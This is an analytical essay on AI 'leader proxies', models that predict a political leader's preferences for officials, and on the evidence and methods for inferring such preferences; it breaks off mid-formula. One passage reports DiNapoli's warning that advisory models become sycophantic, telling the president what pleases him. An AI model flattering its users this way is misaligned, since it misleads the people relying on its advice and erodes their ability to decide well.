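# AI models of a political leader's preferences, and the risks of delegating decisions to them

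## What a leader proxy is and why one has been proposed

A leader proxy is an AI model meant to predict or express what a particular political leader would want. Suppose a low-ranking employee of the United States Treasury has drafted an email and wonders whether it fits presidential guidance. She pastes the draft into a model that works from the president's speeches, orders and posts. The model assesses whether the draft fits and may suggest new wording, but the president never sees the email. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), by the Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli, uses this example to explain an idea from *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein. Rozenshtein had described such a model, which he called "TrumpGPT", as a warning in a lecture in October 2025.

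A proxy is built on a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude. This is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can already answer many questions about any famous politician because its training text included so much about famous politicians.

The simplest way to make a proxy from a language model is persona prompting, in which someone instructs the model to answer as the president would, without changing anything else. The Treasury employee then gets an answer based on how the president appeared in the model's general training data. That picture may be a year old and may owe as much to journalists and satirists as to the president. With retrieval, software searches the corpus (the collection of texts by or about the leader) for passages relevant to her email and adds them to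 the model's input before it answers, so the reply can draw on last week's executive order. In fine-tuning, engineers continue the training on a chosen set of examples, say several thousand past questions, each paired with what the president decided. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A builder can combine all three methods. Rozenshtein speaks loosely of "training" a model on presidential preferences and does not commit to a particular method.

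### The problem it is supposed to solve

Economists and political scientists call it a principal-agent problem when one person, the principal, has to act through another, the agent, who knows more about the task and may want something else. A homeowner has this problem with a builder, and a president has it with a workforce that Rozenshtein puts at nearly 3 million people in some 400 agencies. He quotes Harry Truman's 1952 prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, who was used to the Army, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen".

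In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about the lecture, Goldsmith and Rozenshtein describe how a decision moves up through the government. Officials at one level write a memo and settle the matter among themselves if they can. If they can't, it goes up a level, and then perhaps to committees of deputies and cabinet members. Occasionally a matter is important or difficult enough to reach the president. The great majority of decisions never come close, and the people who make them are mostly career staff whom the president did not choose. The president relies on close subordinates, who rely on theirs, and so on down to the last clerk, which Rozenshtein calls "a principal-agent problem all the way down".

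He gives several reasons why the president's wishes may not be carried out. Civil servants can stall, misread guidance or quietly resist, or they may simply not know what the president wants. A model that answers questions can fix ignorance but not opposition. An official who knows what the president wants but prefers something else will not change course because a model describes it to her more exactly. Changing what she does also requires someone with the power to delay her memo.

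### How "TrumpGPT" would work

The design starts from the president's existing campaign speeches, policy statements, executive orders, social media posts and signing statements (the comments a president issues on signing a bill). This record grows every day. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that the builders would want to filter it because people's views evolve, and that it is not hard to give recent statements more weight than old ones. The lecture calls the result "an algorithmic representation of the president's priorities".

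Agencies would then make the model part of their routine paperwork. They would put every memo through an alignment check, which compares the document with the president's predicted preferences. They would also screen agendas for presidential priorities and compare recommendations with the same predictions. Accounts differ on how binding this would be. DiNapoli's Treasury employee consults the model because she wants to know its answer. In the interview, Rozenshtein described an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before putting any policy into effect, and he said yes when Goldsmith asked whether the basic idea was that every decision, large or small, needed the oracle's approval. Requiring approval would give a veto to whoever controls the model, whereas a model that officials could choose to consult would be a kind of reference work.

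The model goes beyond searching the president's statements when it supplies opinions that he does not have. Rozenshtein reckons that even the most studious president can attend to only 20 or maybe 30 big issues, and that middle management handles everything else. The model would cover everything else too, by extending what the president has said about related issues. It would judge an Environmental Protection Agency rule on wetlands permits by the president's energy policy, guidance on organic labels by the administration's farm priorities, and a decision on rural broadband by the president's remarks about infrastructure. Nobody would need to ask the president about these issues, but an aide would occasionally show him a sample of the model's recent decisions and feed his reactions back into it.

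Rozenshtein guesses that about 99 percent of executive action, by volume, consists of adjudications rather than policymaking. Most of these are informal decisions about things like benefits claims, immigration cases and import fees. A president might want to automate them for speed or accuracy, and also because automated decisions are easier to control from the centre. Rozenshtein thinks a model that scores every asylum application would not be hard to build today, and that officials could tune it to refuse nearly everyone under one president and admit nearly everyone under the next. That example is plausible, but it is far from the original idea of modelling a leader's preferences. A scoring model with a threshold set by an aide could centralise decisions just as well without resembling the president in any interesting way.

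Rozenshtein points to DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, as a sign that the first steps are within reach. In early 2025 DOGE sent mass emails to federal employees, one of which asked them to list their week's accomplishments. According to the lecture, it used Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, to sort the replies. Rozenshtein was more careful with Goldsmith, saying that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far the effort got. Either way, DOGE was monitoring staff, and sorting their replies does not require modeling the president's preferences.

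Goldsmith, who has written for years on presidential power, doubted that a model could stand in for a president on hard decisions. His example was a boat that American forces hit twice in September 2025, during the campaign of strikes off Venezuela. He asked whether a model trained on Donald Trump's preferences would have given the commander the right answer about the second strike. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and may not always exist. He guessed that Trump would have ordered the second strike, so long as it brought no bad publicity, but Trump had by then told reporters that he would not have wanted it. This was the only decision the two men examined closely, and it is hard to say whether a model should have learned from the informed observer's prediction or the president's own account.

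Rozenshtein replied that this is the wrong kind of case, because when a decision is that prominent, people close to the president are already working out what he wants. The model would matter most in the remote corners of government, where no political appointee is thinking about the president's wishes, and least in the White House. He also argues that a proxy, like a self-driving car, should be judged against humans rather than against perfection. It has to do better than the chain of humans it replaces, by enough to justify switching. This standard is fair and assumes much less than perfection, but applying it requires a figure for how well officials guess the president's wishes now, and Rozenshtein does not offer one.

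Goldsmith suggested a less centralised version. A sensible president might prefer the model to learn from a trusted secretary of defence or secretary of state, who might in turn prefer it to learn from an expert further down, so a government would end up with several oracles at different levels. Rozenshtein agreed and thought this would also strengthen presidential control. Goldsmith was very sceptical that the federal government has the competence to build any of this, especially within the three to five years Rozenshtein had in mind. Rozenshtein granted that the all-embracing version was a thought experiment, but said that even a 10 percent stronger presidency is a very big deal for people who study executive power.

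### Why anyone would want one, and why Rozenshtein does not

At present, the Treasury employee's question has to pass through several layers of supervisors, and the answer may take weeks or never come. She probably doesn't ask, and instead guesses based on the news, office talk, and what her boss's boss seemed to like last time. A model of the leader's preferences would answer in seconds. It could also interpret the same facts the same way for two regional offices, while supervisors who have never met might not.

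Goldsmith also pressed a democratic argument. Voters elect the president and do not elect the bureaucracy, and presidents as different as Thomas Jefferson and Franklin Roosevelt tried to impose their will on it. On this argument, a model that follows the president's preferences and keeps within the law is hard to object to. The argument relies on an old view of government, which the law professors Bernstein and Rodriguez (2023) describe as a ladder of command. In this view, officials at each level carry out the decisions of the level above, and all of them should know and implement the president's preferences even where the president has not made the decision. A working proxy would tell them what those preferences are.

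All of these benefits depend on the predictions being right. Consistency can also do harm, because a model that is wrong about the president's preferences misleads every office that uses it at the same time and in the same direction, while a supervisor who misunderstands him misleads only one office.

Rozenshtein would worry more about a model that worked than about one that made mistakes. He suspects that foot-dragging, professional independence and expert dissent, which look like defects to a president, help protect a country from tyranny, and he calls perfect presidential control "a recipe for autocracy". As a test, he suggests imagining the tool in the hands of a president one detests. He presents the design at length because he thinks the Supreme Court's current view of presidential power leads directly to it, and he wants defenders of that view to see this. A paper abstract that the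 Law and Technology Workshop circulated describes the feared result as an executive branch that "thinks with the President's mind", and treats preventing it as a job for Congress and the courts.

Even so, he told his Toledo audience that government agencies should use AI, and that it could bring faster service and less bias. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), which he co-wrote, sets out a research agenda from the premise that AI will sooner or later take over work from federal employees, under this administration or another.

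### Sending information up instead

DiNapoli shares the concern about concentrated power but disagrees with Rozenshtein about which use of AI would be more transformative. He thinks copies of the president's opinions in every office would matter less than a single system in the Oval Office that gathers information from the whole government and helps the president decide. He calls this system the Presidential Model and illustrates it with the Cuban missile crisis. In his example, John F. Kennedy hears his advisers' recommendations and then consults an AI system that has taken in all the available intelligence and can assess each course of action.

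He sketches a hub-and-spoke design. The hub is the interface the president sees. Each spoke is an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and each agent draws on its own streams of classified and unclassified data. Developers could divide the agents like the cabinet, with one each for State, Defense and the Treasury. Or they could divide them by job, with one for briefings and others for legal analysis, meeting preparation and red teaming (attacking a plan to find its weak points).

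DiNapoli gives two reasons for using separate agents rather than a single general one. The first is containment. The briefing agent might hallucinate, stating a falsehood about an adversary as fact. If every agent keeps its own index of data, that falsehood need not spread to the others. The second reason is that separate agents make it easier to tell afterwards which agent did what. The containment argument seems to me only half convincing, since the hub exists to bring the agents' work together for one reader, and a false briefing can reach that reader even if the legal agent never receives it.

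DiNapoli calls the Presidential Model inevitable, mainly because everyone around the president is adopting similar tools. Federal agencies are under orders to use more AI, and company executives already use it to help them think. He cites research by the software company SAP in which 44 percent of senior executives would let AI insights override a decision they had already planned, and another 38 percent would trust AI to make business decisions for them. Executives' answers to a software company are weak evidence about presidents, but the pressure he describes is real. He also raises legal questions, including whether a president may defer to such a model at all.

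The Presidential Model is not a leader proxy as defined here, because it informs the leader, who then decides, and it could work with no record of the leader's preferences. In practice, a government could use both designs. Goldsmith expects AI to help the White House both get information from the agencies and issue orders to them. DiNapoli warns of sycophancy, in which language models tell users what they want to hear, and which could create an echo chamber at this level of government. An advisory model that has learned what pleases the president is already partway to being a proxy, even if nobody intended it, and the president may not notice.

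### Real relatives in Washington and Beijing

Rozenshtein told Goldsmith that one could make the same argument about China, Russia or North Korea, since every ruler has the same trouble with subordinates. The closest existing systems come from more than one country and do rather different jobs.

The Central Intelligence Agency has built chatbot versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a tool developed over two years that lets analysts question a virtual leader. It is meant to help them write profiles that predict how a leader will behave, which the agency has always done. Analysts build those profiles from spies' reports and public information, but the article does not specify which of this material the chatbot uses. Nand Mulchandani, then the agency's chief technology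 officer, cited the tool as an example of an application that the CIA had put into production quickly and cheaply. The agency disclosed very little else and, according to GZERO Media's *Can the CIA's AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders*, would not identify the underlying technology.

The CIA has remained enthusiastic about AI since the change of administration. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it could not wait for a risk-free approach and had to move fast. It is unclear from public accounts whether analysts still use the leader chatbots, or how often the chatbots' answers matched what the real leaders went on to do. Each chatbot is a proxy in the full sense because it imitates a particular leader, but that leader is foreign, and no official in the leader's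 government takes instructions from it.

China's best-known example is a language model built around Xi Jinping Thought, the official doctrine named after China's own leader. A research institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, announced it in May 2024. Accounts differ on how much of its content is Xi Jinping Thought. Zhuang, in *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought*, describes the doctrine as the core of the content, together with selected cyberspace themes. The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* lists seven databases, six mostly about information technology and one containing Xi Jinping Thought. The model could answer questions, outline reports, summarise and translate. It was a closed system for internal use, still in testing, and its makers said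 its main purpose was to demonstrate applications in cybersecurity and IT research. A chatbot that can explain Xi's doctrine may not be able to predict what he would decide about a particular permit.

A newer Chinese system comes closer to the Treasury employee's situation. On 26 June 2026 the state news agency Xinhua launched Xinhua Yudian, or "Xinhua lexicon", an AI agent for political news and theory. Reuters (2026) reported a planned investment of more than 1.1 billion yuan and said that one use would be checking that official documents cite Xi's words accurately. The intended customers include party and government staff, and UDN's *AI浪潮下滿足中共黨政機關需求 新華網斥資52億打造「新華語典」* adds that the operating company, Xinhuanet, already has more than 20,000 government clients. According to Xinhua's *新华语典，重磅发布！* (2026), an official can enter a passage to find its authoritative source, or photograph a page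 to compare it with the original. The system also drafts official documents from preset templates. Xinhua's *主动拥抱人工智能时代的积极尝试* (2026) puts the corpus at several hundred billion characters and says that institutions can have their own knowledge bases installed locally.

This commercially available service automatically checks whether government documents accurately represent what Xi has said. "TrumpGPT" would instead judge whether a document fits what the president would say if asked, which Xinhua does not advertise as a service. As far as public reporting shows, no government has yet deployed a proxy that predicts its own leader's preferences and applies them to officials' decisions.

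## What a leader's public statements reveal about preferences

The design Rozenshtein described would use a president's speeches, posts and orders to predict what the president would choose. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices show they want. A president's public record contains both, such as a campaign speech against farm subsidies and a veto of a farm bill. Most of the record consists of statements, and other people wrote many of them. A model that gives every document equal weight will therefore mix many of the staff's preferences with the president's.

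### The kinds of record

Since at least Franklin Roosevelt's time, the president has been only one participant in the White House operation that produces his prepared speeches. *Beyond the Bully Pulpit* (2017), by the law professor Kate Shaw, draws on speechwriters' memoirs to describe the process. Peggy Noonan, who wrote for Ronald Reagan, recalled that major speeches went to all the relevant agencies and White House offices for comment, and that the last fights over wording took place on the plane or in the limousine. A speech may address Congress, voters, foreign governments and the civil service at once. Giving one takes the president some preparation, and reversing himself later causes him some embarrassment. The State of the Union address, the president's annual message to Congress, often gets a more rigorous review, so it is probably better evidence of what the administration had agreed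 on.

Unscripted remarks appeal to someone building a model of a president because the words are the president's own. One of Bill Clinton's speechwriters guessed that Clinton improvised about a quarter of what he delivered. But an improvising president is speaking to whoever is in the room, gives up almost nothing by saying it, and is often discussing a subject he did not choose. One evening in December 2025, Trump signed an order on AI policy in the Oval Office and took questions from reporters. The index to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) has nearly 40 entries, including gasoline costs, health insurance exchanges, Hezbollah and nuclear disarmament, but some of those subjects may have received only a sentence.

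A social media post takes even less effort, since the president can write one in a minute and delete it just as fast. It reaches supporters, journalists and foreign governments directly. Either the president or an aide may have written it, and style is a poor guide to which. In April 2026, Justice Department officials filed a brief with random capital letters and exclamation marks in a lawsuit over the White House ballroom. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Cites 'Trump Derangement Syndrome' in Ballroom Lawsuit Brief* (2026) compared its tone and grammar to Trump's posts. A model that identified the president's writing by its punctuation might attribute that brief to him, and staff who draft with language models can imitate him even more easily.

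Executive orders are written, legally binding instructions from the president to federal agencies. Their main readers are officials and courts, though the signing ceremony is for the public. An order has greater consequences than a speech because agencies have to act on it and opponents can sue. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews 2026), an annual survey from an institute that campaigns against regulation, counts 225 orders by Trump in 2025, against yearly averages of 46 under Clinton and 38 under George W. Bush.

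Presidents also issue directives in forms other than numbered executive orders. In *Presidential policymaking, 1877–2020*, Kaufman and Rogowski assembled 59,048 documents and found that presidents had increasingly used memoranda in place of executive orders. A corpus limited to executive orders would miss those memoranda. It would also include many ceremonial and routine administrative orders, which is why Kaufman and Rogowski trained a model to identify the significant directives.

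Government lawyers usually draft the president's signing statements for agencies, courts and Congress to read. The president gives up little by issuing one, because the bill becomes law whatever the statement contains. A signing statement is most useful to someone modeling his preferences when he uses it to object to one provision of a bill he otherwise accepted.

Aides may write a veto message, but only the president can decide to veto a bill. Doing so angers the bill's sponsors and risks a public defeat if two-thirds of both houses override him. Even so, the veto shows only that he preferred current law to the bill. If the bill had 300 provisions, the veto alone does not reveal which of them he disliked.

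Appointments and dismissals also require a president to give something up. He has a limited number of senior positions to fill, and many of them require a fight in the Senate. His choice shows whom he trusts, and someone modelling his preferences can infer something about policy from the appointee's known views. But he may have chosen her because she was loyal, or because he owed someone a favour. Public statements are less reliable evidence than these choices, but they make up most of the record, with thousands of social media posts and remarks for every veto.

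### Ghostwriters and agency drafters

Departments and agencies did most of the drafting for about six in ten of the executive orders that presidents issued between 1937 and 2004, even though such orders are written in the president's voice and carry his signature. Agencies outside the president's own executive office wrote between 44 and 49 percent almost entirely by themselves. The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige made these estimates for his book *By Executive Order*, using archives to trace who wrote a random sample of 544 of the period's nearly 5,850 orders. The law professor Christopher Walker reports the results in Notice & Comment's *The Role of Federal Agencies in Presidential Administration*.

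Since the 1930s, presidents have put proposed orders through a procedure called central clearance (Rudalevige, 2023). The president's budget office coordinates what departments want and uses their expertise to vet proposals, including those that begin in the White House. In Rudalevige's sample, the median order took 33 days to produce and the slowest took 1,646.

The legal scholar Tara Leigh Grove interviewed White House officials from four administrations, most recently Trump's first. She concluded that the president usually does not get involved until there is a final draft to sign. His signature is evidence that he was willing to issue the text, but much weaker evidence that he cared about the subject or preferred that wording to another version his staff could have given him. Kaufman and Rogowski similarly do not claim that the directives in their data perfectly reflect presidents' preferences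 or priorities.

Rudalevige's sample ends in 2004, and the 225 orders of 2025 probably did not all go through the same slow bargaining. A faster process might put more of the president's own views into the text, or just as easily more of the views of two or three aides.

Speeches have the same problem. In a 1992 speech, George H. W. Bush announced that he would veto a tax bill. A study that Shaw cites compared drafts of the speech with staff memos and found that speechwriters had more influence over the final text than policy advisers did. A former White House chief of staff said he had expected policy decisions to come before speeches, but found that scheduling a speech often forced the decision. Officials who understand this can use a speech to get a commitment on record without going through the normal policy process.

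Whether ghostwriting is a defect depends on what the proxy is for. If the Treasury employee wants to know the administration's settled position, a text that 12 agencies negotiated may be better evidence than an improvised remark. But Rozenshtein's design is meant to represent the president's priorities. A builder who takes that literally would have to find out which passages the president supplied or changed, and the public text does not show this.

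### Strategy and silence

Leaders also choose words for their effect. A president who threatens a 50 percent tariff may hope to settle for 15. A proxy that interpreted the threat literally would approve a memo preparing for a 50 percent tariff and give a lower rating to one preparing for a deal. Distinguishing a sincere threat from a bargaining position requires knowledge of the negotiation, which a president who is bargaining has good reason to keep private.

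Leaders' public statements contain little text about most subjects. In *Staying on the democratic script*, Cavari, Mate and Sebők (2024) sorted nearly two million sentences from presidential speeches, from Harry Truman's to Donald Trump's, into 20 policy topics. Only about a third of the sentences in presidents' day-to-day remarks concerned policy. Of those, about 40 percent were about international affairs or the general state of the economy, while eight of the 20 topics got less than 2 percent each. The topics are also very broad. Agriculture is a single topic, and a decision about organic labels would be a small fraction of it.

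The reasons for a leader's silence are usually hidden. Rudalevige also found 237 proposed orders that presidents never issued, most commonly because of objections from the bureaucracy (37 percent). Selin, in *Reconsidering Agencies as Active Participants in Theories of Political Control*, notes that an unissued order may be a sign that the system weeded out a bad idea, which is good management, or that the president failed to coordinate his own officials. In the public record, both cases look the same as an idea that nobody proposed.

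### When a statement is not an instruction

Courts have had to decide how to treat presidential speech, and Shaw found their approach largely ad hoc. One Texas court relied on Barack Obama's public statements when it ruled against his immigration programme. Another court used a single presidential speech to reject the government's claim that its policy on gay service members helped national security. A third refused to let a Guantánamo detainee rely on a speech to show that conditions had changed.

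Shaw argues that courts should mostly not give legal effect to presidential speech that aims to persuade, mobilise or tell a political story. She makes exceptions where the president clearly means to enter the legal arena, where the subject is foreign affairs or national security, and where the law makes the government's purpose relevant. Someone building a model of a leader's preferences could use her distinction to separate instructions from other speech, but it would be a mistake to discard the other speech, because a rally speech with no legal force may still be good evidence of what the president wants. That is why courts hearing challenges to Trump's travel ban looked to his statements for evidence of its purpose.

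In 2017 a judge asked government lawyers how official the president's tweets were. They replied in the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Supplemental Submission and Further Response to Plaintiffs' Post-Briefing Notices* (2017) that they were treating the statements at issue as official, whether he made them in a tweet, a speech or an interview. They added that a statement's significance depends on its substance. But in an *Order* of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020), the same judge repeated that an official tweet does not necessarily rest on information in government records.

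A leader's official statement does not necessarily require anyone to act. In September 2018 the White House press secretary announced that Trump had "directed" the immediate declassification of certain pages of a surveillance application. Trump then tweeted that the Justice Department had agreed to release documents but that the inspector general would review them first. The Department of Justice's *Defendant's Renewed Motion for Summary Judgment* (2019) included a sworn statement, from an official who had checked with the White House, that no declassification order existed. The department's lawyers pointed out that Trump had declassified material clearly when he wanted to, as when his counsel sent Congress a letter in an earlier case. According to Georgetown Law's *James Madison Project v. U.S. DOJ* (2020), the court accepted this account.

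A stronger test came that October, when Trump tweeted that he had "fully authorized the total Declassification" of all documents about the Russia investigation, with no redactions. When people suing for those documents asked for them, the Department of Justice replied in its *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Emergency Motion for a Court Order* (2020) that the tweets "were not an order". EPIC (2020), a privacy group and one of the plaintiffs, reported that Judge Reggie Walton rejected the White House's word on what Trump had meant. Walton pointed out that the power to declassify belonged to the president and not to the White House, and demanded the president's own position.

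Trump's chief of staff, Mark Meadows, then asked him about the tweets and reported in the *Declaration of Mark R. Meadows* (2020) that Trump had not intended them as self-executing orders. Meadows also explained that the tweets referred to an authority Trump had already given the attorney general, according to CBS News' *Meadows says Trump didn't intend to order declassification of all Russia probe*. Walton accepted the declaration and did not order the release of any classified material, according to EPIC's *White House* (2020). Grove argues that courts should not credit a White House official's memo clarifying a formal directive after the fact.

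If an official had consulted a proxy in October 2020, its answer based on those tweets would probably have been to release everything, which was reasonable given their plain wording. Correcting that answer required asking the president, which an alignment check is meant to avoid. Formal procedure offers a partial solution. The Department of Justice's *N.Y. Times v. CIA* (2020) summarises an appeals court ruling that even a president must follow established procedures to declassify something. A builder could similarly have the proxy treat only statements made through the proper channel as instructions.

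That rule would miss informal pressure. In September 2025 Trump posted a complaint to his attorney general, Pam Bondi, about the lack of action against his opponents, and demanded justice "NOW!!!". Prosecutors later charged the former FBI director James Comey. Marshall Independent's *DOJ defends Trump's post as it urges judge to reject Comey's effort* (2025) reports that they conceded the president's posts showed he thought Comey deserved prosecution, but maintained that department officials had made the decision. Fortune (2025) quotes Comey's lawyer as saying that if the post was not a direction to prosecute, he would be "at a loss to say what is". On the night of the post, Trump also announced that he would appoint Lindsey Halligan, a White House aide, as the prosecutor in charge. Her appointment is better evidence of what he wanted than the post's emphatic wording.

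Prosecutors in a later case against Comey went further, calling presidential direction of subordinates "a feature, not a bug" in an August 2026 filing while denying that anyone had pressured the prosecutor, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Justice Department Argues It's OK if It's Under Trump Control*. All of these accounts come from lawyers or aides trying to win a case, so even the explanations of what a president meant are strategic speech.

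### Do leaders do what they say?

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson et al., 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries with what governments later did. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfil their pledges, and parties that governed alone kept the most. This is evidence that campaign promises carry some information about what a party will do in office.

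Evidence that parties keep their pledges applies only in part to an AI model of a leader. Parties tend to avoid promising what they cannot deliver or do not want. A good record on pledges is therefore weak evidence about offhand remarks, and no evidence about subjects on which nobody made a promise. A broken pledge is also ambiguous. George H. W. Bush promised no new taxes and then accepted tax increases, which might mean that he never minded taxes much or that he wanted a budget deal more.

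Issuing an order does not guarantee results. *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state* (Kennedy and Rudalevige, 2025) examines whether agencies respond to an order with a final regulation, as researchers used to largely assume they did. If a builder inferred a president's preferences from what his agencies eventually did, the model would reflect the agencies' resistance as well as his wishes.

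Cavari and colleagues studied how consistent presidents are in the topics they talk about. They compared the topics of 73 State of the Union addresses with those of 16,450 day-to-day remarks, using a language model they had trained on sentences coded by people. Across topics, the average correlation between the two was 0.5. In a regression that allowed for differences between presidents and topics, a topic that got one standard deviation more attention in the address got 0.46 standard deviations more in the remarks of January to March, and 0.27 more in those of October to December.

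Presidents seem to keep talking about the subjects they said they would talk about, though less so as the year goes on. But the study counted mentions of a subject, not positions on it, so a president who praised tariffs in January and denounced them in June would look consistent on trade. Someone building a model of a president could use this result to predict which subjects he will raise, but that is of limited help to an official who needs to know which side the president will take.

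### How much one statement should change a prediction

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a statement is weak evidence of a leader's preferences when leaders who disagree with it lose little by making it. Suppose that 100 of 200 leaders favour a policy X and the other 100 do not. X is popular, so 90 of the supporters say "I support X", and so do 60 of the others. Of the 150 who say it, 90 mean it, so hearing the statement raises the probability that a leader favours X from 50 percent to only 60 percent.

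Now suppose some of the leaders do something for X that loses them political support, such as vetoing a popular bill that would have ended it. Again 90 of the supporters would do this, but only 5 of the others. Of the 95 who do it, 90 favour X, or about 95 percent. Supporters were as likely to act as to speak, so the difference comes entirely from how few of the others would act.

One multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, for the statement and 0.9/0.05, or 18, for the act. Seven independent statements would multiply the odds by about 17, nearly as much as the one act. But seven speeches that repeat a line from the same speechwriter are not independent, and may provide little more evidence than one. A corpus is full of such repetition, and a model that counted each copy as new evidence would become far too confident.

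A leader's silence can also be evidence of his preferences. Suppose half of all leaders favour policy X, but only 10 of the 50 who had every chance to say "I support X" and didn't. A leader who stayed silent despite having the chance then has a 20 percent probability of favouring X. If the subject never came up, supporters and opponents were equally likely to stay silent, and the probability remains 50 percent. A model therefore needs information about whether the leader had an occasion to speak, which a collection of his statements will often not show.

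These numbers are invented. A builder would have to estimate real ones separately for rallies, interviews and orders, using past statements that later choices had shown to be sincere or insincere. Experiments would have to measure how much better deeds predict than words. Formal acts also shouldn't all get a ratio of 18, because signing the fortieth order in a stack that aides prepared may be easier for a president than answering a hostile question.

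### Separating preferences from mistakes

Even with better data, a leader's words and actions can be consistent with several different preferences. Suppose a president signs a bill containing a subsidy he has denounced. He may like the subsidy and have denounced it for show. He may dislike it but have wanted the rest of the bill, or he may dislike it and nobody told him it was there. Each explanation combines a preference with an assumption about how he makes decisions and where he goes wrong.

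Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person as a set of preferences plus a planner, the process that turns preferences into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and different combinations of planner and preferences fit it. One is a perfect planner with a single preference, to do exactly what the person does. Another is a planner that always picks the worst option, with the opposite preference. A third is a planner that ignores preferences, with no preferences at all. The observer could not tell these combinations apart even by knowing what the person would do in every possible situation.

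Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, fails here because these absurd pairs are about as simple as any that fit. The description most people would find sensible, with its long list of human wants and weaknesses, is likely to be more complicated.

This may not matter much for a proxy that only forecasts what the president will sign, since it can predict a signature without knowing whether the signature was a mistake. But it will also reproduce his mistakes, such as approving a memo because he would have signed it unread. The problem becomes serious when officials want to know what he would want if he understood the matter, which is roughly what the Treasury employee is asking.

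To infer more, a builder has to make assumptions about the president's errors. A common one is that people usually choose what they value more, and make large mistakes less often than small ones. In its standard form, the probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to exp(β*R*(*a*)), where *R*(*a*) is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably he picks what he values. If a president approves nine requests of some kind for every one he refuses, then β times the difference in value between approving and refusing is ln 9, or about 2.2. That product could come from a strong preference and careless decisions, or from a weak preference and careful ones. The builder can conclude that the president prefers approving, but only by assuming that β is positive.

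If the builder also assumes that the president is equally careful across a set of decisions, the model can compare how much he cares about each. That assumption is doubtful if he read one file closely and signed the next between meetings. Records of what his staff told him before each decision would help the model distinguish ignorance from indifference, but few are public. The builder must also assume that the president's preferences did not change while the evidence accumulated.

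Another option is to give the president's later corrections priority over his earlier behaviour. When Trump said that he would not have wanted the second strike on the boat off Venezuela, a builder following this rule would have recorded a preference against it. The rule is sensible if he was reporting what he had wanted at the time. If he was distancing himself from a decision that had gone badly, the model would learn what he wished he had wanted, and might give the next commander an answer that Trump would not have given at the time.

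## How the model is built

Researchers measured leaders from a distance long before language models existed, because few heads of government agree to be assessed by a psychologist. The older methods reduce a leader's words or choices to a few numbers. An AI proxy has the harder task of responding to a particular memo, but its builder faces many of the same decisions about which evidence to count and how far to trust it.

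### Coding speeches for beliefs

Operational code analysis is a method for inferring from a leader's speeches whether he sees politics as friendly or hostile, and whether he tends to cooperate or fight. Nathan Leites devised it in the early 1950s to forecast the Soviet Politburo's decisions, and later scholars turned it into a system for scoring verbs. *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (Walker, Schafer and Young, 1999) applied it to 12 speeches by George H. W. Bush and eight by Bill Clinton, each at least 1,500 words long.

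For every verb, a coder noted whether the speaker was describing his own side or someone else, and scored the verb on a scale. Punishing scored −3, threatening −2 and opposing −1, while supporting scored +1, promising +2 and rewarding +3. Coders trained for about six hours, until they agreed 90 percent of the time. Some of the indexes built from these codes are subtractions. If 60 percent of the verbs a president applies to other countries are cooperative and 40 percent are hostile, his score for how friendly he considers the political world is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1.

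Software now does the coding. In *Do Campaign Speeches Predict Foreign Policy?*, Özdamar, Halistoprak and Young (2023) ran it on ten of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign speeches, about 21,000 words. His score for the friendliness of the political world was 0.14, against an average of 0.39 for American presidents, and his score for his own cooperativeness was 0.30, against 0.59. They concluded that he would avoid foreign commitments with no quick return, and that his later decision to withdraw from Syria should not have surprised anyone. But they published this after the decision, so it was not a forecast.

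Another team had used a different sample of Trump's speeches and got 0.26 and 0.19. Özdamar and colleagues call these differences slight, since both teams put him in the same broad category. I am less reassured, because the gap on the first index is about 1.7 times the standard deviation among presidents. Trump could look extreme or fairly ordinary depending on which speeches the model's builder samples.

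Ghostwriting is a problem here too, so Walker and colleagues treat the result as the administration's operational code and don't try to separate the president from his advisers. The codes they measured for Bush and Clinton were fairly stable over time, but Walker, Schafer and Young (1998) had earlier found that Jimmy Carter's view of the political world shifted significantly after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Even a stable and accurate code is very general. It might help an analyst guess how a president will respond to a threat, but it can't help an official with a question about farm subsidies.

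Language models now do much of this sort of coding. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, cites research in which ChatGPT-4 classified political tweets better than experts or paid online workers did. The task gets harder as the categories get finer. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), models had to work out who was acting on whom, whether the action was verbal or physical, and whether it was cooperative, before choosing a label such as "threaten" or "sanction". Four open models, given relevant definitions from the codebook, scored between 0.55 and 0.67 on these detailed labels, where 1 is perfect, and between 0.77 and 0.85 with only two labels. A proxy makes a similar judgement whenever it decides whether a passage supports a memo.

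### Placing texts on a line

Text scaling needs no coders and no list of categories. Its best-known version is Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, used to place German parties from 1990 to 2005. The input is a table showing how often each word occurs in each document. The model treats the count of word j in document i as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with an average rate λ_ij given by

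log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j θ_i

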